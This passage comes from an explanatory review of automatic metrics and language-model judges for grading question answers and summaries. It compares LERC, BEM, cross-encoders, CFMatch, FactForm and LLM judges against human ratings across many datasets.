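All of BEM's training ratings come from one dataset. For MOCHA, Chen and colleagues collected ratings of 40,000 candidate answers from six datasets: NarrativeQA, DROP, Quoref, MCScript (everyday stories for children), CosmosQA (common sense in blog posts) and SocialIQA (social situations). Crowd workers saw the passage, question, reference and candidate, and rated the candidate on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the 2019 study.

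The researchers used these ratings to train LERC, a BERT model that reads the passage as well as the question, reference and candidate. They first trained it to predict whether the first, the second or both of two options from a multiple-choice test were correct. They then trained it to predict the human rating of a candidate by minimizing the squared error.

To test LERC on unfamiliar questions, the researchers trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings.

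| Test dataset | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | LERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| MCScript | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| CosmosQA | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SocialIQA | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DROP | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Quoref | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

LERC did best on every dataset in the table, but its lead over METEOR ranges from 0.03 on Quoref to 0.19 on MCScript. The researchers also tested a BERT model trained only to rate the similarity of general sentences. It averaged 0.68 and did slightly better than LERC on DROP and Quoref, the two datasets where systems copy answers from the passage. So for copied answers, training on ratings of other kinds of answers gave no improvement over training on general sentence similarity.

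LERC also made little use of the passage. Of two versions trained without the first stage, the one given only the reference and candidate had an average correlation of 0.74 on the validation data, and the one given all the inputs had 0.73. The full LERC, trained with both stages, reached 0.76.

The mix of candidate sources probably raises some of these correlations. Many candidates came from GPT-2, an early language model that often failed at common-sense questions. Others came from backtranslation, which translates the reference into another language and back. Most of the top-rated candidates for CosmosQA and SocialIQA were backtranslations, so a metric could do well there by distinguishing reworded references from GPT-2's answers. On SocialIQA's validation data, LERC's correlation was 0.78 overall but 0.60 within each of the two sources.

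Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 200 minimal pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same question in similar words. In one passage, Taylor gave Kendall a raise and a promotion, and the question is how to describe Taylor. "Taylor appreciates Kendall" is a perfect answer and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" is completely wrong, but they have the same token F1 because they contain the same three words. The table shows how often each metric preferred the better answer, with ties counted as half.

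| Metric | NarrativeQA | MCScript | CosmosQA | SocialIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 53% | 54% | 52% | 55% | 54% |
| ROUGE-L | 53% | 57% | 53% | 53% | 54% |
| METEOR | 60% | 62% | 57% | 53% | 58% |
| BERTScore | 70% | 58% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| LERC | 80% | 87% | 73% | 81% | 80% |

The averages for ROUGE-L and METEOR are calculated from the four dataset figures, because the averages printed in the paper don't match them. Guessing would identify the better answer in 50% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 7 points on 200 pairs, so BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L are no better than chance and METEOR is barely better. LERC still scored the worse answer higher in about one pair in five.

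LERC's largest errors include scores that are too low and scores that are too high. It gave 1.1 out of 5 to "She was an escort" where the reference was "Prostitution", and 4.3 to "kind" where the reference was "mean". It gave full marks to "19" as the age at which a character had a bounty on his head, although the reference was "18". Overlap scores would give that answer 0, in agreement with the raters.

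### Reading two answers together

The cross-encoder of Risch and colleagues, a larger relative of BERT, was trained on pairs of ordinary sentences that people had rated for similarity, so it needs no ratings of answers. It takes the two answers as a single text, without the question, and returns a similarity score.

The researchers compared the cross-encoder with a bi-encoder, which converts each answer into a single vector and takes the cosine similarity of the two. A bi-encoder takes less compute when scoring answers from many systems, because the reference vectors can be stored and reused. A cross-encoder has to process every pair in full, but it can compare the answers word by word.

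| Pearson correlation with human labels | F1 | BERTScore | Bi-encoder | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, some shared words | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD, no shared words | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| GermanQuAD, some shared words | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GermanQuAD, no shared words | 0 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| NQ-open, some shared words | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| NQ-open, no shared words | 0 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

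The cross-encoder's advantage is clearest for pairs of answers that share no words, which F1 always scores as zero. On SQuAD, its correlation with human judgements for these pairs is 0.56, close to the 0.61 between two annotators.

Training on sentence similarity accounts for much of the improvement. Computing BERTScore with vectors from a model trained this way raised its correlation on SQuAD pairs without shared words from 0.27 to 0.52. BERTScore's poor results on answers are therefore partly due to its vectors, not only to how it matches them.

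On NQ-open, even the cross-encoder's scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the labels for answers that shared no words with the reference. Those labels record whether an answer is correct, and no similarity measure can identify a correct answer that differs in meaning from every reference.

### Smaller repairs of F1

Other researchers kept the overlap scores and corrected particular faults. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *KPQA*, weighted each word by its importance to the question. They trained a BERT model to predict which words answer a question, using sentences that contain the answer. Each word's predicted probability is its weight in precision and recall.

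In one of their examples, the question is how many steps a hypothesis test involves. The reference is "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test", and the candidate is "There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test". Under SQuAD's rules, the reference has seven tokens, the candidate has eight, and they share six, so the wrong answer has an F1 of 12/15, or 0.80. If "four" and "seven" each have a weight of 0.9 and every other word has 0.02, the shared words total 0.12, out of 1.02 in the reference and 1.04 in the candidate, and F1 drops to 0.12. In the published example, the weights lower ROUGE-L from 0.71 to 0.13, while raters gave the answer 0.06 on the same scale.

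The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of correctness. The answers in MS MARCO (web search questions) and AVSD (dialogues about videos) are full sentences.

| Dataset | Average answer length in words | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L with weights | BERTScore | BERTScore with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 16.6 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| AVSD | 9.4 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
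| NarrativeQA | 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| SemEval | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the small gains on NarrativeQA to its short answers, in which nearly every word is important. The larger gains on SemEval, where answers are even shorter, don't fit this explanation. Some of the gain on MS MARCO comes from training on data from the same source. Without those data, weighted ROUGE-L falls from 0.70 to 0.60, still well above the unweighted score.

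Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, wanted a metric that needs little more compute than F1. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with the words of the question, reference and candidate as inputs, along with F1, precision and recall. The classifier can therefore learn when a given F1 is high enough instead of applying one cut-off to every question. They trained it on the SQuAD ratings used for BEM, their own labels for ROPES answers, and about 4,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate rules from quiz competitions.

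| Method | Time for 10,210 questions | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2 seconds | none |
| CFMatch | 14 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| BERT classifier, graphics processor | 10 minutes | 440 MB |
| BERT classifier, ordinary processor | 98 minutes | 440 MB |

The evidence for CFMatch's accuracy is weaker. The researchers tested it on 371 disputed answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. CFMatch judged 36% of them correctly, F1 30%, and a BERT classifier trained only on the SQuAD ratings 27%. Accepting every answer would have been right 68% of the time. Because these answers had divided human experts, the results are little evidence of how the metrics handle ordinary answers, but they show that learned metrics can't make up for missing knowledge. One dispute was over whether "endoscope" was acceptable where the reference was "laparoscope".

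### Answers unlike the training data

BEM's 90% accuracy on SQuAD doesn't carry over to every dataset. On 1,688 answers to ROPES questions, Li and colleagues found that BEM's verdicts differed from their judgements 702 times, while those of F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 differed only 51 times. BEM accepted "planet A" for "planet B", "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "more" for "less". Such wrong answers are probably too rare in SQuAD for BEM to have learned to reject them. F1's results here depend heavily on the cut-off, and lowering it to 0.3 raised the number of differences to 303.

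LERC had a similar problem when moved to SQuAD, where it was slightly less accurate than F1 with a tuned cut-off. BEM did better on NQ-open. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. However, those answers were spans that a system had copied from passages, as were the answers in BEM's training data.

Answers that a language model writes freely are harder to judge. The model may add a false detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, and Bulian and colleagues report that BEM generally accepts such additions. In BEM's training data, any extra detail came from the passage and so was usually true.

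The CFMatch experiments suggest that this leniency can be severe. A BERT classifier trained on the SQuAD ratings accepted 83% of the answers that Llama 2 7B, a small open model, gave to NQ-open questions. These answers have no human ratings, but people accepted only 71% of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers to a sample of NQ-open questions, and Llama 2 7B is unlikely to be more accurate than that much larger model.

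Training on modern models' output largely solves the problem of style. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with the same inputs as BEM on about a million answers from 36 recent language models, labelled by a larger language model. They compared it with a common procedure that asks models to end with "Final answer:", extracts the text after it, and scores that text with ROUGE-L.

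| Dataset | Used in training? | Extraction and ROUGE-L | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes | 75.6% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 72.3% | 89.3% |
| CoQA | No | 67.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | No | 77.0% | 88.2% |

These figures measure agreement with the larger model's labels, not with people's judgements. Eleven human evaluators agreed with 97.5% of those labels on a sample, but the sample also covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where correctness is easier to judge. The classifier takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, or just over half an hour for 10,000 answers.

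Format still matters. A version trained only on answers in the "Final answer:" format was 84.3% accurate on free-form answers, while one trained on free-form answers was 91.6% accurate. Including the question also helped more than it had with BEM. Without the question, average accuracy on the four datasets fell from 89.2% to 84.2%.

The same study tested BLEURT, an older learned metric for general text, and found accuracies of only 24% to 47% on these datasets. The small and large versions of BLEURT had identical accuracies on all four, which suggests that nearly all their outputs were below the cut-off of 0.5 and so counted as rejections. BLEURT may still rank better answers above worse ones, since its Spearman correlation on the SQuAD ratings was 0.64, higher than BERTScore's but lower than F1's.

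Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed metrics for generated text in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* and found similarly uneven results. Developers had validated the metrics on different tasks and datasets and with different correlation coefficients, so a high published correlation was weak evidence that a metric would do well elsewhere. They recommend choosing metrics for the task and using several that complement each other.

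### Question-based metrics for summaries

Some learned metrics for summaries generate questions from one text and answer them from another, like the fact-checking method that Wang, Cho and Lewis proposed. The choice of texts determines what the metric measures. QAEval checks whether a candidate summary contains the important content, by generating questions from the reference and answering them from the candidate. To check whether the candidate is faithful to the article, FEQA generates questions from the candidate and answers them from the article.

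Many of these metrics compare the answers by exact match (EM) or token F1, so they have the same faults as those scores. In *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch and Roth (2022) tested whether a better comparison would help. They labelled 600 pairs of answers as having the same meaning or not, and used the best cut-off for each comparison method.

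| Metric and data | Best blind guess | EM | F1 | BERTScore | LERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval, TAC 2008 | 51.5% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| QAEval, SummEval | 78.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| FEQA, SummEval | 56.5% | 76.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

LERC was clearly better than F1 only for QAEval on SummEval. QAEval takes its expected answers from human references, which often reword the article. In one example, LERC gave 0.62 to "emergency responders" and "paramedics", which have an F1 of 0. FEQA compares the summary with the article, and SummEval's systems copied so heavily from the article that F1 was enough.

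Better grading of the answers hardly improved the metrics as a whole. The next table gives Kendall's τ with expert ratings, first across systems and then for individual summaries.

| Metric | TAC 2008, systems | SummEval, systems | TAC 2008, summaries | SummEval, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
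| QAEval without grading | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| QAEval with EM | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| QAEval with F1 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| QAEval with LERC | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The version without grading counts a question as correctly answered whenever the model finds any answer in the summary. It did almost as well as the others on SummEval, because those summaries are mostly accurate and any answer found in them is usually right. On TAC 2008, EM was the worst way to grade individual answers but gave the highest correlation across systems, probably because errors on many questions averaged out.

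BERTScore did better on summaries than on short answers. On SummEval, its τ of 0.75 means it ordered about 87% of the pairs of systems as the experts did, compared with 75% for ROUGE-1. But SummEval has only 16 systems, and on TAC 2008, which has 58, BERTScore led ROUGE-2 by 0.01. For individual summaries, no metric in the table had a τ above 0.40.

Judging faithfulness was harder still. On SummEval, the Pearson correlation with expert ratings of consistency was 0.13 for ROUGE-1, 0.25 for ROUGE-2, 0.17 for BERTScore and 0.20 for FEQA with F1. FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially created examples to predict whether two texts are factually consistent, did best at 0.34. Its lead over ROUGE-2 is modest for a model built for this purpose, but the experts rated the summaries 4.7 out of 5 for consistency on average, so there were few errors to detect.

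## How closely do language model judges agree with people?

BEM, LERC and BERT-as-a-Judge had to be trained on thousands of graded examples. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions, so a team can use it on a new kind of answer or summary straight away. Its agreement with people ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance, depending on what it judges.

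### Prompts and rubrics

To grade a short answer, a program puts the question, the reference and the candidate into a prompt and asks for a verdict. The prompt that Ho and colleagues used is typical:

1. It describes the task, which is to evaluate an answer by comparing it with the reference and the question.
2. It gives the criteria. An answer is correct if it matches the reference or is a valid alternative, such as another way of writing a name. Otherwise it is incorrect.
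3. It shows six graded examples. In one, "American" is correct where the reference is "United States". In another, a full sentence about an actress is incorrect because it gives the wrong birthday.
4. It presents the question, reference, candidate and passage for the judge to grade.

Ho and colleagues used the language model judge only when an answer didn't exactly match the reference, which saved computation and gave nearly the same scores as judging every answer. The judge put its verdict between two markers so that a program could read it.

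For summaries, the prompt usually contains the source article and a rubric, but no reference summary. Under the rubric of Nguyen and colleagues, the judge marks clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5 and explains each mark in a sentence or two. Many such rubrics follow G-Eval, a method that Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023. In G-Eval, a language model reasons through the evaluation step by step and then enters a score, as if filling in a form.

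In early tests on SummEval, language model judges already agreed with expert ratings more closely than ROUGE did. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared GPT-4's scores with the experts' separately for each system. For two of the systems, the Spearman correlations across the four qualities ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. ROUGE-1's correlations with the same experts ranged from 0.08 for fluency to 0.30 for relevance, according to *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023). That test pooled the summaries of all systems, which probably made the experts' ratings easier to match because pooled summaries differ more in quality than one system's do.

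ROUGE-1 correlates much better with human judgements when scores are averaged for each system. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports system-level correlations of 0.51 to 0.74 for ROUGE-1 on SummEval. Correlations for ROUGE and a language model judge should therefore be compared only at the same level, either single summaries or whole systems.

### Agreement on answers

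Language model judges agree most with people when they compare a short answer with a short reference. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark answers right or wrong. Two people checked its marking by comparing 400 answers with their references, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The answers came from three question-answering datasets and two collections of mathematics problems.

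The judge agreed with one person on 98.8% of the answers (κ = 0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (κ = 0.93). The two people agreed with each other on 97.5% (κ = 0.95), so the judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

κ was this high partly because the researchers chose equal numbers of answers that the judge had marked right and wrong, which made chance agreement only 50%. If 90% of the answers had been right, the same 97.5% agreement would have given a κ of (0.975 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.86. The mathematics problems probably also raised κ, since it is usually easy to see whether two numbers are equal.

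Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, tested a judge on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts. They report that a judge agreed poorly with people when it graded a whole list at once, so they grade the items one by one. A program splits the candidate and reference lists into items and pairs them to maximize their total ROUGE-1 overlap. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, then marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and any leftover candidate item counts as wrong. Pairing the items first reduces the number of judgements for a ten-item list from a hundred to ten.

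Human graders marked 3,313 items from the answers of three recent models:

| Automatic grader | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.8% | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-1 with a cut-off of 0.5 | 89.3% | 0.74 |

The κ values imply that people rejected about three quarters of the items, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 75% of the time. The judge made a third fewer errors than ROUGE-1, a modest gain. ROUGE-1 did well because most items are names, dates or titles, which people rarely reword. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran don't report how often human graders agreed with each other, so we can't tell how much the judge could still improve.

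The judge's errors mostly cancelled out over whole lists. Its F1 for a list (a score that combines precision and recall) had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the F1 from human marks. For each of the three models, the judge's average was one to three points too low on a 100-point scale. The judge's size made little difference, since a judge with 4 billion parameters ranked one model's answers almost exactly as GPT-OSS-120B did (ρ = 0.97).

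Agreement was far lower on longer answers about university rules. For *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 gave its answers to 43 questions scores from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer). The researchers measured agreement with a weighted κ, which gives partial credit when two scores are close.

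| Task | κ between judge and people | κ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, right or wrong | 0.93 and 0.97 | 0.95 |
| List items, right or wrong | 0.79 | not reported |
| Policy answers, groundedness | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Policy answers, correctness | 0.14 | 0.60 |

A short reference, such as a date, is enough to settle most cases. An answer about exam rules can be partly right, so the grader has to decide how much an omission matters. The three people often split between 1 and 2 for correctness and gave the same score on only 56% of the answers. But human disagreement can't explain all of the difference, because the judge's κ is also low for groundedness, where people agreed well.

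The judge was also too lenient: its average correctness score was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people. The chatbot ran on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that a university can host cheaply. When Farinas and colleagues switched to the uncompressed version on another host, the human average rose to 1.43, while the judge's rose much less. A university that relied on the judge would have underestimated how much correctness it lost by choosing the cheaper setup.

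With the uncompressed model, the judge's κ for correctness was 0.46, and it gave the same score as people on 30 of the 43 answers, up from 18. Farinas and colleagues believe that judges agree more with people when the answers are better. That is plausible, but the two setups also differed in their software, and κ from 43 answers has a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

Using several model judges doesn't remove the need for human ratings, because the judges could agree with each other and still all be lenient in the same way. On the uncompressed model's answers, GPT-5.4 and two other large models agreed with each other on correctness about as well as the three people did (Krippendorff's α was 0.71 for the models and 0.64 for the people).

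### Answer types, prompt wording and self-preference

Even among short answers, some kinds are harder to judge than others. Ho and colleagues broke down the results of their best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, by kind of answer. Its average correlation with human verdicts was 0.85. Eight models answered each question, so there are eight times as many answers as questions.

| Type of answer | Questions | Answers | Pearson correlation with people |
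|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 42 | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 58 | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 20 | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 30 | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 9 | 72 | 0.35 |

The judge was too lenient about jobs. For a question about which profession two men shared, the reference answer was "actor". The judge accepted a list of five professions that began with "actor", but the human annotator rejected it. For another question, the reference listed three jobs, "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and the judge accepted "hip hop artist" alone. The problem seems real, but the figure of 0.35 comes from only nine questions, and the perfect score for dates comes from two.

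Ho and colleagues also varied the prompt. The table gives the average correlation with human verdicts.

| Judge | Original prompt | Reworded | Without examples | Without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

They conclude that the prompt has little effect. This is fair for Qwen, but the smallest judge improved from 0.65 to 0.80 when the prompt contained no examples. All three judges did better without the passage, probably because comparing two short answers is simple and a long passage is distracting. Judgements of summaries may be more sensitive to the prompt. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, adding instructions or definitions changed ChatGPT's correlations considerably, especially at the system level, but seldom improved them.

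A judge might also favour its own answers. To test this, Ho and colleagues had seven models grade answers that four of them had written. They counted the cases in which a model accepted its own answer and all six others rejected it. This happened with 5.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that didn't exactly match the reference, and with between 0.1% and 0.6% of such answers from each of the other three models. In one case, Llama was asked for Abigail's nickname, answered "Abigail", and accepted that answer although the reference was "Abby".

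Llama's 5.8% may reflect poor judgement more than self-preference, since a weak judge might also be the only one to accept other models' wrong answers. Chauhan and colleagues found no sign of self-preference either. Their judge agreed with people equally well on its own answers and on GPT-4o's (κ = 0.95 for both). In the tests by Farinas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among those of seven models, but the two outside judges also ranked GPT-5.4's answers first and scored them higher than GPT-5.4 had.

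### Gaps in the references

A judge that compares answers with references will tend to reject a correct answer that the references omit. Human graders who work from the same references may make the same mistake, so high agreement with them doesn't show that the judge avoids it. This limitation applies to the κ values of 0.93 and 0.97, because Chauhan and colleagues' annotators also compared each answer with its reference.

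Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, avoided the problem by having people check the facts. The answers came from EVOUNA, which Wang, Cheng and colleagues built to test automatic grading. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts. Their agreement was κ = 0.74, and a third annotator settled their disagreements. Of the 400 answers, 272 were right, 112 were wrong, and the other 16 were undecidable or gave no real answer.

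In the table, the first error is the average score of wrong answers, and the second is the average amount by which the scores of right answers fell short of 1.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Whole reference appears in the answer | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Judge with references only | 0.03 | 0.20 |
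| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The judge was much better than token F1 but still gave correct answers only four-fifths of full credit. The main cause seems to be incomplete references. In an earlier sample of 624 answers, a judge of this kind wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. Feng and colleagues also looked at 26 factually correct answers that were labelled wrong in EVOUNA, where the labels follow the references. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

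Feng and colleagues designed FactForm to fill these gaps. A program searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer can't influence which evidence it finds. A language model then condenses the results into a short note. The judge accepts an answer that matches a reference. If there is no match, it checks the answer against the note, and if the note is inconclusive, it uses its own knowledge. An answer with a material factual error loses most of its credit, even if it matches a reference.

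The extra evidence cut the credit withheld from right answers from 0.20 to 0.08 but raised the credit given to wrong ones from 0.03 to 0.07, so which grader is better depends on the mix of answers. If a share p of them is right, the total error is p times the credit withheld from right answers plus (1 − p) times the credit given to wrong ones. By this measure, FactForm is better when more than about 28% of the answers are right. Most systems in use are above that threshold, but the ListQA items are below it, because people accepted only about a quarter of them.

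Judges probably tend to give too much credit when they have no reference, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-5.4 was more generous than people about exam rules, and *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* reports that GPT-4 was too generous about news summaries. Neither result shows how often a judge without a reference would accept a plainly wrong answer.

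### News summaries

Nguyen and colleagues compared ROUGE with three open models used as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Linkbricks V6. They also combined the three models' scores by majority vote, using the middle score when all three differed. The table gives Kendall's τ with human ratings on SummEval. These appear to be system-level figures, judging by which ones are statistically significant.

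| Measure | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Linkbricks V6 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Majority vote | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

A τ of 0.84 means that the vote ordered about 92% of the pairs of systems as people did. Deutsch, Dror and Roth had estimated that two human rankings based on different sets of 100 articles would have a τ of about 0.80 to 0.85. For accuracy, then, the vote was about as close to the human ranking as a second human ranking would be. (The comparison slightly favours the judges, because they rated the same summaries as the people did.)

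Nguyen and colleagues conclude that combining judges consistently works better than using one, but in their results Linkbricks alone beat the combined vote on coverage and coherence. Judges also differed widely, with τ for coherence ranging from 0.37 to 0.76.

High correlations on SummEval should be treated with some caution because, with only 16 rated systems, a measure can do well by detecting some trait that the better systems happen to share. The Dale–Chall formula, which measures how hard a text is to read from its sentence length and unfamiliar words, doesn't use the article. Yet its τ was 0.60 for coverage and 0.53 for coherence, close to or above Llama's results.

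The two QAGS collections test something more specific, which is whether the article supports each sentence of a summary. Three crowd workers judged each sentence, and the summary's score is the average of their verdicts. The correlations are again Kendall's τ, calculated over individual summaries.

| Measure | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| SummaC | 0.37 | 0.48 |
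| BARTScore | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Majority vote of judges | 0.62 | 0.65 |

SummaC is a trained metric that estimates whether the article implies the summary. BARTScore measures the probability a pretrained model assigns to one text given another, and the figures are for its better version. The judges clearly lead on XSum, where summaries reword the article heavily. On CNN/DailyMail, Nguyen and colleagues put the lead over older metrics at 0.17, but they leave out BARTScore. Including it reduces the lead to 0.08.

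The advantage disappeared in some other genres. For the accuracy of single summaries of Reddit posts, the vote and ROUGE-2 both had a τ of 0.29. On scientific papers, the vote had a τ of 0.40 for accuracy and SummaC had 0.70. On government reports, no judge or combination of judges had a τ above 0.02 for coverage, compared with 0.58 for SummaC.

Nguyen and colleagues blame the length of these documents, which they give as about 27,000 words on average. But their table also gives XSum's one-sentence summaries an average of 105 words, so the unit is almost certainly characters. If so, the documents average about 4,000 to 5,000 words, and these judges had trouble with texts of ordinary length. Larger and newer models may do better.

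### Machine summaries against human ones

A judge can also choose the better of two summaries instead of giving marks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested whether such choices depend on how many words the summaries share. They collected 6,744 machine summaries of articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, another summarisation dataset. Nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters made more than 94,000 choices between a machine summary and the human reference.

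Fang and colleagues controlled for length by keeping only references of 95 to 105 words and asking the models for summaries of about 100 words. Each judge saw the article and the two summaries in both orders. Choosing the same summary both times counted as a preference, and choosing the same position both times counted as a tie. The researchers measured overlap by averaging two versions of ROUGE and two of BLEU. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55, so they also had models rephrase the references while keeping long phrases intact.

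The judges rarely preferred the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest model preferred the machine summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one, even when a model with 1 billion parameters wrote it. Once overlap passed 0.5, Mistral 7B chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time. When overlap was high, the judges often chose by position. Smaller models tended to pick the first summary and larger ones the last.

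Part of this trend would appear with any judge, because the more words two summaries share, the less reason there is to prefer one. If the summaries were identical, every choice would depend on the order in which they were shown and count as a tie. The more informative result is how rarely the judges chose the human summary.

Fang and colleagues call this a bias, but they collected no human preferences for the same pairs. The judges may be partly right, because SummEval's experts and Zhang and colleagues' crowd workers also rated many machine summaries above CNN/DailyMail's references. Either way, such a judge will often disagree with ROUGE, because the summaries it most clearly prefers to the reference are those with the lowest ROUGE scores.

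### Scores that bunch together

Language model judges that assign scores often give nearly the same high score to every system. In one early case, *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* reports that GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system full marks for consistency, so the correlation with human ratings could not be calculated for that system.

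Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, found the same pattern with newer systems. They used a G-Eval-style rubric to score five models on three public collections of long documents. The table gives the lowest and highest model averages on a scale of 1 to 10. A hallucination score of 10 means the judge found nothing invented.

| Documents | Overall judge score | Hallucination score |
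|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 9.01–9.42 | 9.99–10.00 |
| Government reports | 9.00–9.34 | 9.97–10.00 |
| Patents | 9.23–9.55 | 10.00 |

Models can still be ranked when their average scores fall within a narrow range. The scientific collection has 6,440 papers, so if the scores of single summaries had a standard deviation of 1 point, each average would have a margin of error of only about 0.02 points. The overall scores could then separate most of the models, but the hallucination scores could hardly do so.

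The scores could also be high because the summaries are accurate. SummEval's experts gave even much older systems an average of 4.7 out of 5 for consistency. Fahimi and colleagues had a judge check summaries of contracts fact by fact, and it rated between 95% and 100% of the facts as faithful for each of the eight models tested. So splitting a summary into single claims doesn't spread the scores out if there are few errors. Human ratings would show whether the judge missed errors, but the study has none for these summaries.

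Fahimi and colleagues then had models summarise several related documents in 100 words and found four problems:

1. The judge mistook omissions for inventions. Hallucination scores fell by about 5 points on average, because the judge treated details that a summary had left out as evidence against it.
2. ROUGE-L and the judge picked different best models in all four comparisons. Without human preferences, there is no way to know which was right.
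3. ROUGE-L was about twice as high for government reports as for company earnings calls, although the researchers considered the summaries equally good. This problem concerns ROUGE alone.
4. The model that most often broke the 100-word limit received the highest score from the judge.

The first and last problems may have the same cause, since a summary over the limit can leave out less. The wording of a rubric can also encourage this mistake. Nguyen and colleagues define accuracy for their judges as whether the summary contains the same information as the original document, which no summary can do in full.

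As an alternative, Fahimi and colleagues have GPT-4.1 list the facts in a document once, label each as main or supporting, and check every summary against the list. Their fact preservation score is the share of main facts a summary keeps, multiplied by the share of supporting facts it leaves out. A summary that keeps two of four main facts and one of three supporting facts scores 2/4 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.33.

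The new score spreads the models out much more than the judge's scores do. On contracts, it ranges from 0.16 to 0.50, while the judge's accuracy-related scores differ by less than 0.06. This wider range isn't evidence that the new score agrees more closely with people. A summary that keeps every main fact and every supporting fact scores 0, although a reader might find it excellent. On a set of screenshots that people had also summarised, the human summaries scored 0.40, below seven of the eight models.

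## When does the choice of measure change a conclusion?

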